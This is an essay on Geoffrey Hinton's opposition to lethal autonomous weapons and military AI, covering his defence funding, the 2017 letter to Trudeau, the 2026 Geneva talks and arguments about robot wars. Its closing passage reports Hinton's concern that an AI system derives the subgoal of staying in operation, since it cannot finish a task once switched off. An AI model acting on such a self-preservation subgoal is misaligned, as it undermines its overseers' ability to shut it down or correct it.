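# Geoffrey Hinton's opposition to lethal autonomous weapons and military AI

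## Military research money and Hinton's decision to leave the United States

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist and a founder of deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which networks of simple, neuron-like units learn from examples. Born in London in December 1947, he studied experimental psychology at Cambridge and took a doctorate in AI at Edinburgh. After postdoctoral work in Sussex and San Diego, he taught for five years at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 1987 he moved to the University of Toronto, where he has been based ever since, apart from three years in London. He also worked half-time for Google from 2013 to 2023. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for discoveries that, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". He is now as well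 known for his warnings about AI as for helping to build it, and some of those warnings concern war. He signed a 2017 letter asking Prime Minister Justin Trudeau to back a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets, and he objects to AI laws that exempt the military. Accounts of his life usually trace this opposition to 1987 and his unwillingness to take American defence money.

### Who decides on the attack

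A *lethal autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. An example is a drone that a commander sends to patrol an area, where its software compares the camera image with stored patterns of military vehicles and steers into whatever matches. A drone that a pilot flies from a distant base, watching the camera feed and firing by hand, is not a lethal autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target and orders the strike, even if software keeps the aircraft level. The same is true if the pilot marks a tank on the screen and the drone flies the last kilometre by itself, keeping the tank in view even after the radio link drops, because a person still decided to attack that tank.

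*Meaningful human control* is the standard that a person, not a machine, judges whether a target is legitimate and decides to use lethal force. The pilot who fires by hand can meet this standard. The pilot who marks the tank can also meet it, given enough time and information to judge what is on the screen. The patrolling drone does not meet it because it is designed to attack without a person making these decisions.

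*Military AI* is a much broader term than lethal autonomous weapons. It covers any use of AI by armed forces, including planning, intelligence and targeting support as well as weapons. A program that sorts hours of drone video for human analysts is military AI, even though it isn't a weapon. A person can therefore oppose lethal autonomous weapons and accept many other military uses of AI, or object to all of them. A further question is whether to accept a defence agency's grant for research that doesn't involve weapons. Hinton faced that question before the others.

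### Defence money at Carnegie Mellon

In the 1980s the Department of Defense paid for most AI research in the United States. Some of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose programme managers typically set a technical challenge and a performance target, then paid research groups to reach it. The research offices of the navy and the air force also gave contracts to universities. Neural networks were unfashionable, but the military funded research on them too. In *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, Anderson (1986) credits three contracts with the Air Force, whose Avionics Laboratory was one of the backers.

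In an interview with his former colleague Tom Mitchell (Mitchell, in *Machine Learning*), Hinton recalled that Nico Habermann, the head of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, worked with the Defense Department and set up an institute that Hinton could not enter because he was a foreigner. The two men still got on well. Hinton described himself as a long-haired "leftie" who told Habermann at the job interview that he was not doing it for the money. He said he then found that his salary was $10,000 below that of the next-lowest-paid professor.

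Hinton had no say over his colleagues' contracts or his department's general dependence on the Pentagon, but he could choose where to seek his own funding, because American professors apply for research grants themselves. For his first three years in Pittsburgh he managed without military money. His list of grants in Hinton (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, begins with $462,011 from the System Development Foundation, a private body, for work on "massively parallel networks of neuron-like processors" from October 1982 to September 1985. The same foundation later bought him a computer and paid for three more months of research, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for workshops. He could therefore avoid defence money, at least while a private foundation was willing to back an idea that most of the field thought hopeless.

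### Why he moved

The simplest account of the move, which The Telegraph gave in 2017, is that Hinton left in protest against Defense Department funding. According to the Canadian technology site BetaKit, he told the New York Times in 2023 that he left because he would have had to take Pentagon funding, and that he opposes the use of AI on the battlefield.

Onstad (2018) gives a fuller account in *Mr. Robot*, published in the magazine Toronto Life. It describes Hinton as a "proud socialist" who was troubled by Ronald Reagan's foreign policy, especially in Central America, where the administration was arming rebels in Nicaragua and supporting the government in El Salvador's civil war. Hinton and his wife Ros, a molecular biologist, planned to adopt two children from South America and did not like the idea of raising them in a country involved in such a conflict. Onstad then adds that the military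 funding of AI "didn't sit well with Hinton either". The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which backs unorthodox work that might not find money elsewhere, also offered him academic freedom and a decent salary. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Geoffrey Hinton* puts the Canadian funding first and the objection to military AI second.

These versions don't contradict one another, since Hinton could have disliked his funders and his government and also had a good job offer. Two of the reasons are closely related, because the war policy and the research money came from the same administration. But these are recollections from at least thirty years later, and the ones that stress the Pentagon date from a time when Hinton was already speaking publicly about killer robots or the dangers of AI. He may naturally have come to emphasize the reason that best fitted his later views. Onstad's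 list is more believable because its mix of reasons is untidy. On that account, the defence money was a real reason for leaving but probably not a sufficient one. He might have put up with the funding for longer if not for Reagan and the adoption, and it is hard to see where he would have gone without CIFAR's offer.

The timing supports one part of his story, that staying would have meant taking military money. In the summer of 1987, just as he was moving, a DARPA official commissioned a group of advisers to define a programme in neural networks, according to the foreword of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). About a year later, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* carried a notice that the agency was expected to announce two-year seed grants and that the study had suggested raising the funding over eight years. Hinton left just before the Pentagon took a serious interest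 in his speciality, though he can hardly have known that when he accepted the Canadian offer. If he had stayed, the most obvious new source of money for his work would have been the military funding he disliked.

### What the funding acknowledgements show

"Would have had to take" suggests that he had not taken any yet. The acknowledgements in his own papers show that he had.

The US Navy partly funded the most influential work of Hinton's career, two papers on backpropagation written with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Backpropagation, which is still used to train nearly all neural networks, compares a network's output with the desired output, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts the connections to reduce it. Hinton did not invent the method alone, and has never claimed to, but the two papers made it famous.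 The technical report, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985), credits a contract with the US Office of Naval Research and grants from the System Development Foundation. The short version published in *Nature* a year later, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), thanks the same two bodies.

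A possible defence is that the navy was paying Hinton's co-authors, and he merely shared a byline with them. The cover form of the 1985 report lists the University of California, San Diego, where Rumelhart and Williams were based, as the organisation that performed the work. Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon on foundation money.

That defence works for 1985 but not for 1986. Hinton's own list of grants includes $394,843 from the Office of Naval Research, held jointly with the psychologist James McClelland, for a project called "Learning in massively parallel networks". The grant began on 1 January 1986, the day after his last grant from the System Development Foundation ended. At nearly $200,000 a year, it was the largest of his Pittsburgh grants by annual value. He also won a much smaller grant from the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder, starting in May 1986.

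The papers that followed support this. The cover form of *Experiments on learning by back propagation* (Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton, 1986) lists Carnegie Mellon itself as the performing organisation and the Office of Naval Research as the sponsor. A 1987 journal article by Plaut and Hinton credits what is evidently the same contract. *Connectionist learning procedures*, a long survey that Hinton published alone in 1989, also credits it, two years after he had left the country. The grant ran until the end of 1987, six months after the move, and journals are slow to publish, so the 1989 acknowledgement most likely refers to the earlier funding rather than new money.

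None of this was weapons research. The money came from the navy's programmes on personnel and training, and both technical reports are marked unclassified and approved for public release. In the main experiment of the 1986 report, a network learned to tell whether a faint signal in a noisy, artificial sound pattern rose in pitch at the start or stayed level. It was right 97.8% of the time, and the three researchers hoped to extend the method to real speech. The report is about speech, though a navy might also use a method that picks signals out of noise to listen for submarines.

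Hinton did accept military money during his American years. He did without it for three years, took a substantial naval grant when his private funding ended, and left for Canada before that grant ran out. He came to reject such money, and relying on it may well have been part of the reason, though he has not said so. These sources do not show him turning down a particular defence grant, but he left a system in which he would have needed more of them.

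### Who paid in Canada

Hinton's record of his research grants, which runs to 2013, lists no defence agency after the naval award of 1986. CIFAR made him a fellow in its first programme, on AI and robotics, and he built up his research in Toronto with support from CIFAR and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. The council's first operating grant was $36,000 a year for three years. An Ontario research centre and a federal robotics network added larger sums, Apple and DuPont paid for applied projects, and Microsoft and Google gave gifts. When he set up a neuroscience unit at University College London, the Gatsby Foundation gave £10 million over a decade. In 2004 CIFAR committed $2.5 million to a five-year programme under his direction, which kept a small group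 of neural-network researchers together until the rest of the field accepted their approach. CIFAR renewed the programme for the same amount in 2009.

Hinton certainly deserves some credit for this record. His list of awards covers twenty-six years without a defence grant, which fits what he says about his motives. But he compiled the list himself, and a list of awards cannot show whether he turned anything down. Abstaining also became much easier once he moved to Canada, where civilian councils fund most academic computer science, so a colleague who stayed in Pittsburgh and did without DARPA's money would have given up more.

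Hinton did not take military funding, but his work still benefited from what that funding had produced. In 2009 two of his students showed that neural networks could beat the established technology at the first stage of speech recognition, turning sound into likely speech sounds, and the big technology companies took notice. Hinton told Mitchell that the method worked for speech sooner than for vision partly because speech researchers had large collections of data, which they had "because of the DARPA speech project". Using that data wasn't hypocritical, since anyone may use a published dataset, but it shows that his choice concerned whom he would work for and answer to. No one in the field could have kept their research free of defence money in any stricter sense.

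Hinton also declined a seat on the board of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. The post had nothing to do with drones and would not have paid for his research, so an objection only to autonomous weapons or the Pentagon would not explain his refusal. It suggests a wider reluctance to lend his name to the security services, including those of his adopted country.

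### Google and Project Maven

Hinton was working for a company when he next faced the question of military work. In 2012 he and two students set up a small firm and auctioned it to the big technology companies from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe. They stopped the bidding at $44 million because they wanted to go to Google. Hinton told Mitchell that he had enjoyed a summer there with the engineer Jeff Dean's group and thought a pleasant place to work mattered more than a higher price. His account of the sale doesn't mention any military work the bidders might do.

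In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. Maven was military AI that supported analysts, not a lethal autonomous weapon, but many Google employees thought it was too close to one. Thousands signed a protest letter in the spring of 2018. Google then announced that it would let the contract lapse and published a set of principles that ruled out work on weapons, a promise it has since dropped.

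Hinton had been a Google vice-president since October 2016, so he held that post during the Maven contract, though it was not under his authority. His public conduct in those years is a poor guide to what he thought of the contract. He told the New York Times, in an interview relayed by BetaKit, that he had not signed two open letters about AI in 2023 because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had resigned. His job had not stopped him from speaking publicly about weapons, since he signed the letter to Trudeau while he was a vice-president, but that letter was addressed to a government, and protesting against Maven would have meant criticising his employer.

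Hinton did not leave Google over military work either. BetaKit reported that he resigned so that he could speak more freely about the risks of AI. But a year later, in an interview for a history of AI at Edinburgh (Galanos, 2024), he said that he left "because I was old" and used the occasion to warn people, chiefly about machines that might escape human control.

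## The 2017 letter to Justin Trudeau and the treaty it asked for

Hinton began to campaign against autonomous weapons soon after he joined Google. In October 2013 he endorsed an open letter in which more than 270 engineers, computer scientists and other experts called for a ban on weapons that decide to use force without human control, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2024 Nobel laureate in Physics raises concerns about killer robots*. In July 2015 he signed an open letter with far more signatories, released at an international AI conference by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* lists Hinton as a signatory alongside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook.

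The 2015 signatories argued that if any major power pressed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". According to CTV News' *Job losses and killer robots* (2024), they also thought autonomous weapons were ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a chosen ethnic group. They wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute (2015) at one point counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers in AI and robotics. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, gives a later total of nearly 35,000 "AI and tech experts", but that figure seems to include everyone who signed.

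In 2016 Michael Fallon, then Britain's defence secretary, replied to a letter from members of the AI community asking his government to consider a ban on autonomous weapons. He thought that fully autonomous systems were many years away, if they ever came, and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent supporter of a treaty, quoted the reply to a House of Lords inquiry, in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), but did not say who had signed the letter.

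Britain was partly responsible for its own trouble with the definition. Russell explained that the British government counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could grasp "higher-level intent", and called anything that followed identifiable rules automated. By that definition, even a patrolling drone that picks its own targets would probably be automated. Ministers could therefore promise never to use autonomous weapons without giving up any existing weapon. The government gave a different reason for opposing a treaty when it replied to UNA-UK, a charity that supports the United Nations, and its partners. It said that new technology might help armies protect civilians, so a treaty that held it back "would be counterproductive".

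### The letter of 2 November 2017

Hinton's next petition was addressed to his own prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and this time he was one of its five authors. Kerr, Bengio and colleagues (2017) wrote to Trudeau in *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* eleven days before a new group of government experts on autonomous weapons was due to meet in Geneva. Ian Kerr, who held a chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, was the only author who was not a computer scientist. The others were Hinton, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Rich Sutton of the University of Alberta and Doina Precup of McGill University. Kerr was the main press contact, and Bengio and Precup took technical questions, so Hinton's name may have mattered more than his part in running the campaign.

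The five signatories asked Canada to announce its support for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva forum where states discuss them. The CCW restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, and campaigners hoped for a new one on autonomous weapons. The signatories also asked Canada to commit to working with other states on a new international agreement to achieve the ban. They did not say that this agreement had to come from the CCW.

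Canada would have been the twentieth country to back a ban and the first NATO member to do so. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, listed the other nineteen in The Conversation, including Mexico, Pakistan, Egypt, Cuba and the Holy See. Walsh had organised a parallel letter to the Australian prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, with nearly the same wording. When both came out, the Canadian letter had 216 signatures and the Australian one 122, according to The Independent's *‘Killer robots’ that can decide whether people live or die*. The Canadian list later grew to more than 650.

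Kerr and his co-authors argued that weapons which remove meaningful human control "sit on the wrong side of a clear moral line". Kerr added in a separate statement that efficacy alone could never justify handing life-or-death decisions to machines, whichever side used the weapons. If that is right, a machine that made fewer mistakes than a soldier would still be unacceptable. Kerr and his co-authors also made the practical argument that such weapons would let armies fight on a greater scale than ever and faster than people can comprehend. That prediction might turn out to be wrong if the technology improved or rules of engagement were tightened.

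The claim about speed also explains why they wanted a treaty and not just a promise from Canada. If fighting becomes too fast for people to follow, an army that waits for a person to approve each attack will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Few governments would accept that disadvantage for long unless their enemies did too.

Hinton's press statement was milder than Kerr's, and he mentioned neither a moral line nor the speed of war. He said AI could improve people's lives in many ways, but researchers needed to push for its good uses "by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons systems". He was talking about scientists' duty to the public, and someone could agree with him without accepting Kerr's view that efficacy is irrelevant.

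### What the letter would leave lawful

The letter's title refers to the weaponization of AI in general, but its requests concern only weapons without meaningful human control. Piloted drones would stay lawful, normally including those that steer themselves into a target the pilot has chosen, and the ban would not cover support software such as Project Maven's. A signatory could have worked on any of these, or taken a grant from the navy, without contradicting the letter.

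The word "meaningful" is hard to apply in some cases. If a program proposes hundreds of targets a day and an officer approves each after looking at it for a few seconds, a person formally decides on every attack, but it is doubtful that the officer is judging anything. Kerr and his colleagues did not say how much time or knowledge the officer would need. A two-page appeal can reasonably leave that out, but a treaty would have to settle it. They also dropped the word "offensive", which had limited the 2015 proposal. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is plainly defensive, but whether the 2017 wording would allow it depends on whether destroying a missile counts as lethal force.

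### The landmine precedent

The letter's model was the Ottawa Treaty, the international ban on anti-personnel landmines. Kerr and his colleagues told Trudeau that Canada could reclaim the "moral leadership" it had shown when Lloyd Axworthy, then foreign minister, initiated the ban in 1996. They added that Trudeau's father had first appointed Axworthy to the cabinet. The Australian version of the letter cited nuclear non-proliferation instead, so the choice of precedent was partly an appeal to national pride.

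Still, the comparison is a good one in some ways, since a mine also kills without a person choosing the particular victim. Hinton evidently had strong feelings about mines. In Times Higher Education's *Tech without humanities ‘ends in situations like that of Uighurs’* (2021), he described American work on "self-healing" minefields, in which the mines re-establish themselves after some have gone off. He called it "completely obscene" to talk of healing from the mines' point of view, which he blamed on too much military funding and too little of the humanities.

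The history of the Ottawa Treaty is also a warning about the first of the letter's two requests. States had tried to deal with mines through the CCW, but agreed only to new restrictions, not a ban. Axworthy then started talks outside the CCW among governments that already wanted a ban. The talks finished in little more than a year, and over 160 states eventually joined the treaty, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving.

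### Canada's response

Trudeau's government later adopted a goal close to the letter's. In December 2019, his mandate letter to a new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, included the task of advancing international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The researchers deserve some of the credit at most, since others had been pressing for the same thing. One was Mines Action Canada, which had also campaigned against landmines and which praised Hinton's part in the 2017 letter when he won the Nobel Prize. The word "fully" also gave the government, like Fallon before it, plenty of room to decide which weapons the ban should cover.

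The mandate letter, an instruction to a minister, did not make Canada the leader Hinton and his colleagues had hoped for. Canada was not among the seven countries that proposed starting treaty negotiations in 2026 (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama).

### How the Geneva talks ended

The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice any one of its 128 member states can block a text. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and campaigners have done well there. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another in 2024 by 166 to 3. But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and these two did not create a treaty. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted treaty negotiations to start by the end of 2026, so the CCW's review conference that November was the obvious chance.

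On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. The group, led by Ireland, planned for experts to meet for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war.

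Russia objected to the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates carried on informally to get round its veto.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed between drafts. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some states wanted to "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and an "instrument" instead of a "protocol". On Friday night, the majority gave up "protocol" and accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".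 Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still negotiate an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both were removed, and states would only "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will report back in 2028.

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and presents the result as a victory for Russia and the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The new instrument could in theory still be binding, but Russia and the United States can each veto that in 2028 just as easily. The CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons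 in thirty years, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, like Russia, had resisted binding rules. Under a consensus rule, such countries can let the most stubborn member take the blame for blocking an agreement, so changing Russia's mind would probably not have been enough to secure one.

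The remaining option is the second request of 2017, a new agreement with whichever states are willing. Løvold thinks that governments serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW, as Axworthy did. They could write a stronger text that way, but it is less clear how much good it would do. An army that gives up mines while its enemy keeps them loses only a useful defensive weapon. If Hinton and his co-authors were right about speed, giving up autonomous weapons alone could put an army at a much greater disadvantage, and the countries whose signatures mattered most would be the least likely to join. A treaty among willing states might still make the weapons disreputable and shrink the market for them, but that is less than Hinton and his co-authors hoped for in the letter.

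### The chemical weapons model

Hinton himself has usually cited other precedents. In a January 2017 interview carried by BBVA's *Geoff Hinton* (2017), months before the letter to Trudeau, he said that the world needed "new things like the Geneva Conventions" to limit autonomous weapons, and imagined someone like Hitler in charge of fleets of small drones. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* that, after leaving Google, he suggested that a global agreement similar to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 might be a good first step towards rules for AI weapons. In an October 2023 interview on the American programme *60 Minutes*, he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots, as Hogg (2023) paraphrases him in *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’*. Taken literally, this would also cover robots under human control,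 which the 2017 letter would have allowed, but a paraphrase is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is more ambitious than the Ottawa Treaty. Its members, including the United States, Russia and China, must declare and destroy their stocks, and international inspectors visit military sites and civilian chemical plants. Hamilton points out that it did not prevent what investigators found were likely chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria in 2017 and 2018. That is a serious failure, but it does not prove the convention useless, since members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023. The larger problem for Hinton's comparison is that most armies had become able to do without gas, while they are still finding new uses for drones. TechBriefly (2026) reported that by June 2026 Hinton himself had told NBC News that the war in Ukraine had complicated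 his view.

Hinton does not expect governments to act in time. In 2024 he told the BBC that rules like the Geneva Conventions would probably come only after very nasty things had happened. Most earlier weapons bans followed that pattern. States outlawed the use of gas in 1925, after the First World War had shown what it did, and banned mines after decades of civilian deaths. Blinding laser weapons, which the 2015 open letter cited, are a good counterexample. States banned them in 1995 through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, before any army had put them into general use.

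### Could inspectors tell?

An autonomous weapon is harder to identify than a blinding laser, which is a distinct object. Two drones might differ only in their code, with one waiting for a pilot's command and the other choosing its own targets. Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords inquiry, asked Russell how inspectors who can spot a drone factory would judge "lines and lines of code".

Russell largely conceded the point about code. Trying to contain the software was "probably futile", he said, and an army could reprogram its drones as soon as the inspectors had left. He therefore argued that a ban should apply to the physical weapons. In his view, autonomous weapons are so dangerous because they need no pilots, so a few people could launch tens of thousands at once. Making that many requires mass production, which is hard to hide. A small group could still convert a few civilian drones in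 a workshop, but it would do better to fly so few by hand. For civilian parts, he proposed controls like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are meant to stop factories from diverting ordinary chemicals into weapons.

He also suggested two rules for drones that people fly. Designers would have to leave an "air gap", a physical separation between the onboard computer and the circuit that fires the weapon, so that new software alone could not turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. The number of drones would also have to be reasonable for the number of piloting stations. An army with 50,000 drones and 200 stations, for example, would have to explain how people could pilot them all.

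These are better answers than the objection usually gets, and they show that a treaty need not depend on reading code. The air gap would work best for a drone that drops a grenade or launches a missile, and less well for a drone that is itself the bomb. Once a pilot has armed that kind of drone, the software that steers it into a chosen tank could also steer it into something else. To close that loophole, a treaty might have to forbid drones from steering themselves in the last stretch, even toward a target a person has picked. The treaty the 2017 letter asked for would have left such drones lawful, and they are the ones an army most wants when the enemy is jamming its radio links.

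## Hinton's arguments against autonomous weapons and the case of Ukraine

Hinton's biggest worry is that having autonomous weapons would lead governments to start wars. Campaigners for a ban usually argue that, once a war had begun, the weapons would kill the wrong people or make decisions that only a person should make.

### Dead soldiers as a restraint

Hinton argues that a powerful country could easily defeat a small, poor one, but its government hesitates because "the bodies of teenagers come back in bags" and voters get angry. If robots do the fighting, he reasons, no bodies come back, and the government loses its main reason to hesitate. He made this argument at least three times in 2025: in July in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), an episode of the One Decision podcast; in August to the journalist Katie Couric; and in November to Senator Bernie Sanders at Georgetown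 University.

Arms makers also profit from a long war, because the army has to replace every robot it loses and the public now has less reason to oppose the war. Landymore (2025), in *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society*, reports that Hinton told Sanders that robot wars overseas would suit the American military-industrial complex because there would be no dead soldiers to cause "political blowback".

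Others made this argument before Hinton. In a guest post about drones, The American Prospect quotes Peter Singer, a writer on military technology (not the philosopher), who thought politicians would treat war differently once they could avoid "the political consequences of the condolence letter". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), similarly warns that piloted drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they give governments the impression of less risk.

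Hinton's own example doesn't fit his argument well. He told Sanders that robots would make it easier to invade "little countries like Granada", presumably meaning Grenada, the Caribbean island that the United States invaded in 1983. Nineteen of the human soldiers Ronald Reagan sent there died, but most Americans approved of the invasion. Ten years later, 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, and Bill Clinton soon announced that the troops would leave Somalia. The number of deaths was almost the same, so the public's reaction must also depend on whether the war looks quick, successful and worth fighting.

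### An invented example

A small calculation shows the argument's assumptions. Suppose a government attacks when its expected gain, *G*, exceeds the financial cost, *M*, plus the political damage from deaths on its own side. If it expects *D* deaths and each one does political damage worth *c*, it attacks when *G* > *M* + *cD*. The numbers below are invented for illustration and are in billions of dollars, with *c* set at 0.01, or $10 million per death.

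| Invading force | Expected gain | Money cost | Own deaths | Political cost | Total cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 10 | 14 | No |
| Robots | 10 | 6 | 20 | 0.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Robots, against cheap drones | 10 | 11 | 20 | 0.2 | 11.2 | No |

The first two rows illustrate Hinton's argument. Robots cost more than soldiers, but using them removes nearly all the political backlash, so the invasion goes ahead.

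In the last row, the defender has cheap drones and destroys 5,000 more robots, worth $1 million each. If it takes ten $1,000 drones to destroy one robot, the defender spends $50 million and the invader loses $5 billion. The invasion is no longer worthwhile, even though hardly any of the invader's soldiers would die.

This result also reverses if the invader's robots cost only $100,000 each. The extra losses then come to $0.5 billion, the total is $6.7 billion, and the attack becomes worthwhile again. The outcome depends on which side can destroy more for its money, and nobody can work that out just from knowing that the weapons are autonomous.

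The value of *c* also varies between governments. A ruler who controls the press might suffer only a fifth as much political damage from each death. An invasion with soldiers would then cost 6 in total, and the ruler would attack even without robots. Russia has continued its invasion of Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties. The restraint Hinton describes works best on democracies, so his argument is mainly a warning about what countries like the United States would do.

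The calculation does not include the defender's dead. This is the strongest moral point in Hinton's favour, because a government that reasoned this way would count only its own losses.

### What the experiments found

There is good evidence that deaths reduce support for a war. The political scientist John Mueller found in the 1970s that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If that pattern holds, the early deaths reduce support the most, so a government would have to replace nearly all of its soldiers with robots to avoid the backlash.

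It is less clear that people support a war more readily when machines will fight it. Schulzke and Walsh (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested this with survey experiments that described a possible military operation to members of the public and varied whether drones or ground troops would carry it out. Support was higher for drones, as Hinton would expect. But people may have preferred drones for reasons other than protecting soldiers. In a later book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Schulzke and Walsh also mention greater accuracy and less risk to civilians.

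Another problem with the comparison is that people who read about drones and people who read about ground troops may be imagining different conflicts, since a president may choose drones because a mission is unusually dangerous for troops. Other researchers repeated the design in three experiments but told their subjects that the choice of force had depended on the weather. Support for the operation was then no different for drones than for troops.

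In surveys of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, respondents in all three countries preferred drone strikes to traditional operations, but information about the reduced risk to soldiers had no significant effect. This may only be because they already knew that drones kept soldiers safe.

These results weaken Hinton's argument, though they don't refute it. The surveys measured what people thought of an operation in advance, whereas Hinton is talking about their anger when soldiers' bodies come home. The surveys also mostly concerned limited strikes. Today's drones can't occupy a country, and it is hard to know how voters would feel about an invasion by machines that could occupy one.

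In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied what happens after a clash. He ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to the other side shooting down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, then checked the results with survey experiments on military officers. He argues that drones lead governments to use force more often but also help keep crises from escalating, because losing a machine gives governments less reason to retaliate. The wargames mainly tested the claim about escalation, and the results supported it.

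In June 2019, at a time of high tension, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World (2022) credits the lack of a crew with keeping the incident from starting a wider war. Donald Trump said at the time that he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The indifference to lost machines that Hinton fears can therefore also prevent a war. It helps most when two armed states confront each other, and does little for a poor country that cannot shoot back.

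All of this research is about drones with human pilots, which exposes a gap in Hinton's argument. A pilot at a distant base is as safe as an officer who launches an autonomous drone, so if safe soldiers make war too easy, piloted drones are objectionable too, yet the treaty Hinton asked for in 2017 would have left them lawful. The best answer is Stuart Russell's point that without pilots, a few people can launch huge numbers of weapons. A government would need such numbers to replace its infantry with robots. On this view, autonomy greatly worsens a problem that already existed with piloted drones.

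### Could the weapons save lives?

On One Decision, Hinton recalled a reply that was probably the one Michael Fallon sent in 2016. He said it gave a page and a half of reasons why there was no need to worry yet, then explained that the weapons might be very useful. Hinton told this as a joke about civil servants, but the point about usefulness is a serious argument.

Its best-known defender is Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car because waiting to see who is inside could be fatal. A robot can wait because the army can accept losing it. It also doesn't get angry or take revenge for a dead friend. Arkin concludes that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than people do. The American government has made a broader claim. According to TechBriefly, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 suggested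 that proper use of military AI could protect American troops and reduce harm to civilians.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for a ban, doubts that the machines would be so careful. He points out in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) that nobody knows how armies would test the weapons or how reliable they would be, and that researchers keep finding new biases in software that makes judgments about people. This is a good reason to distrust the weapons until someone has tested them properly, but it would no longer be one if the tests went well.

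Arkin's argument also depends on the army wanting to obey the law. UN News (2025) reported that the Russian military had been attacking the Kherson region of Ukraine with drones for months, mainly targeting civilians. People evidently controlled those drones, but this did not protect the civilians. Autonomous drones might have been no worse. But software set to attack civilians will do so, whereas a pilot can refuse an order to attack them and may testify about it later.

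Hinton's argument also answers Arkin, even if Arkin is right about the robots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that autonomous weapons halve the civilian deaths in each war but make wars three times as frequent. Civilian deaths then rise by half. The extra wars happen because the weapons save soldiers' lives, which their supporters count as a benefit. Whether the weapons save lives overall therefore depends on how many more wars they would cause, and the experiments give no reliable figure for that.

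### Armed machines and loss of control

Hinton also connects the weapons with his better-known fear that AI will escape human control. An AI system with a goal can derive subgoals that help it reach that goal. His example on One Decision is a system that has to get from Britain to North America and derives the subgoal of getting to an airport. Staying in operation is a useful subgoal for almost any task, because a system can't finish its work once it is switched off.

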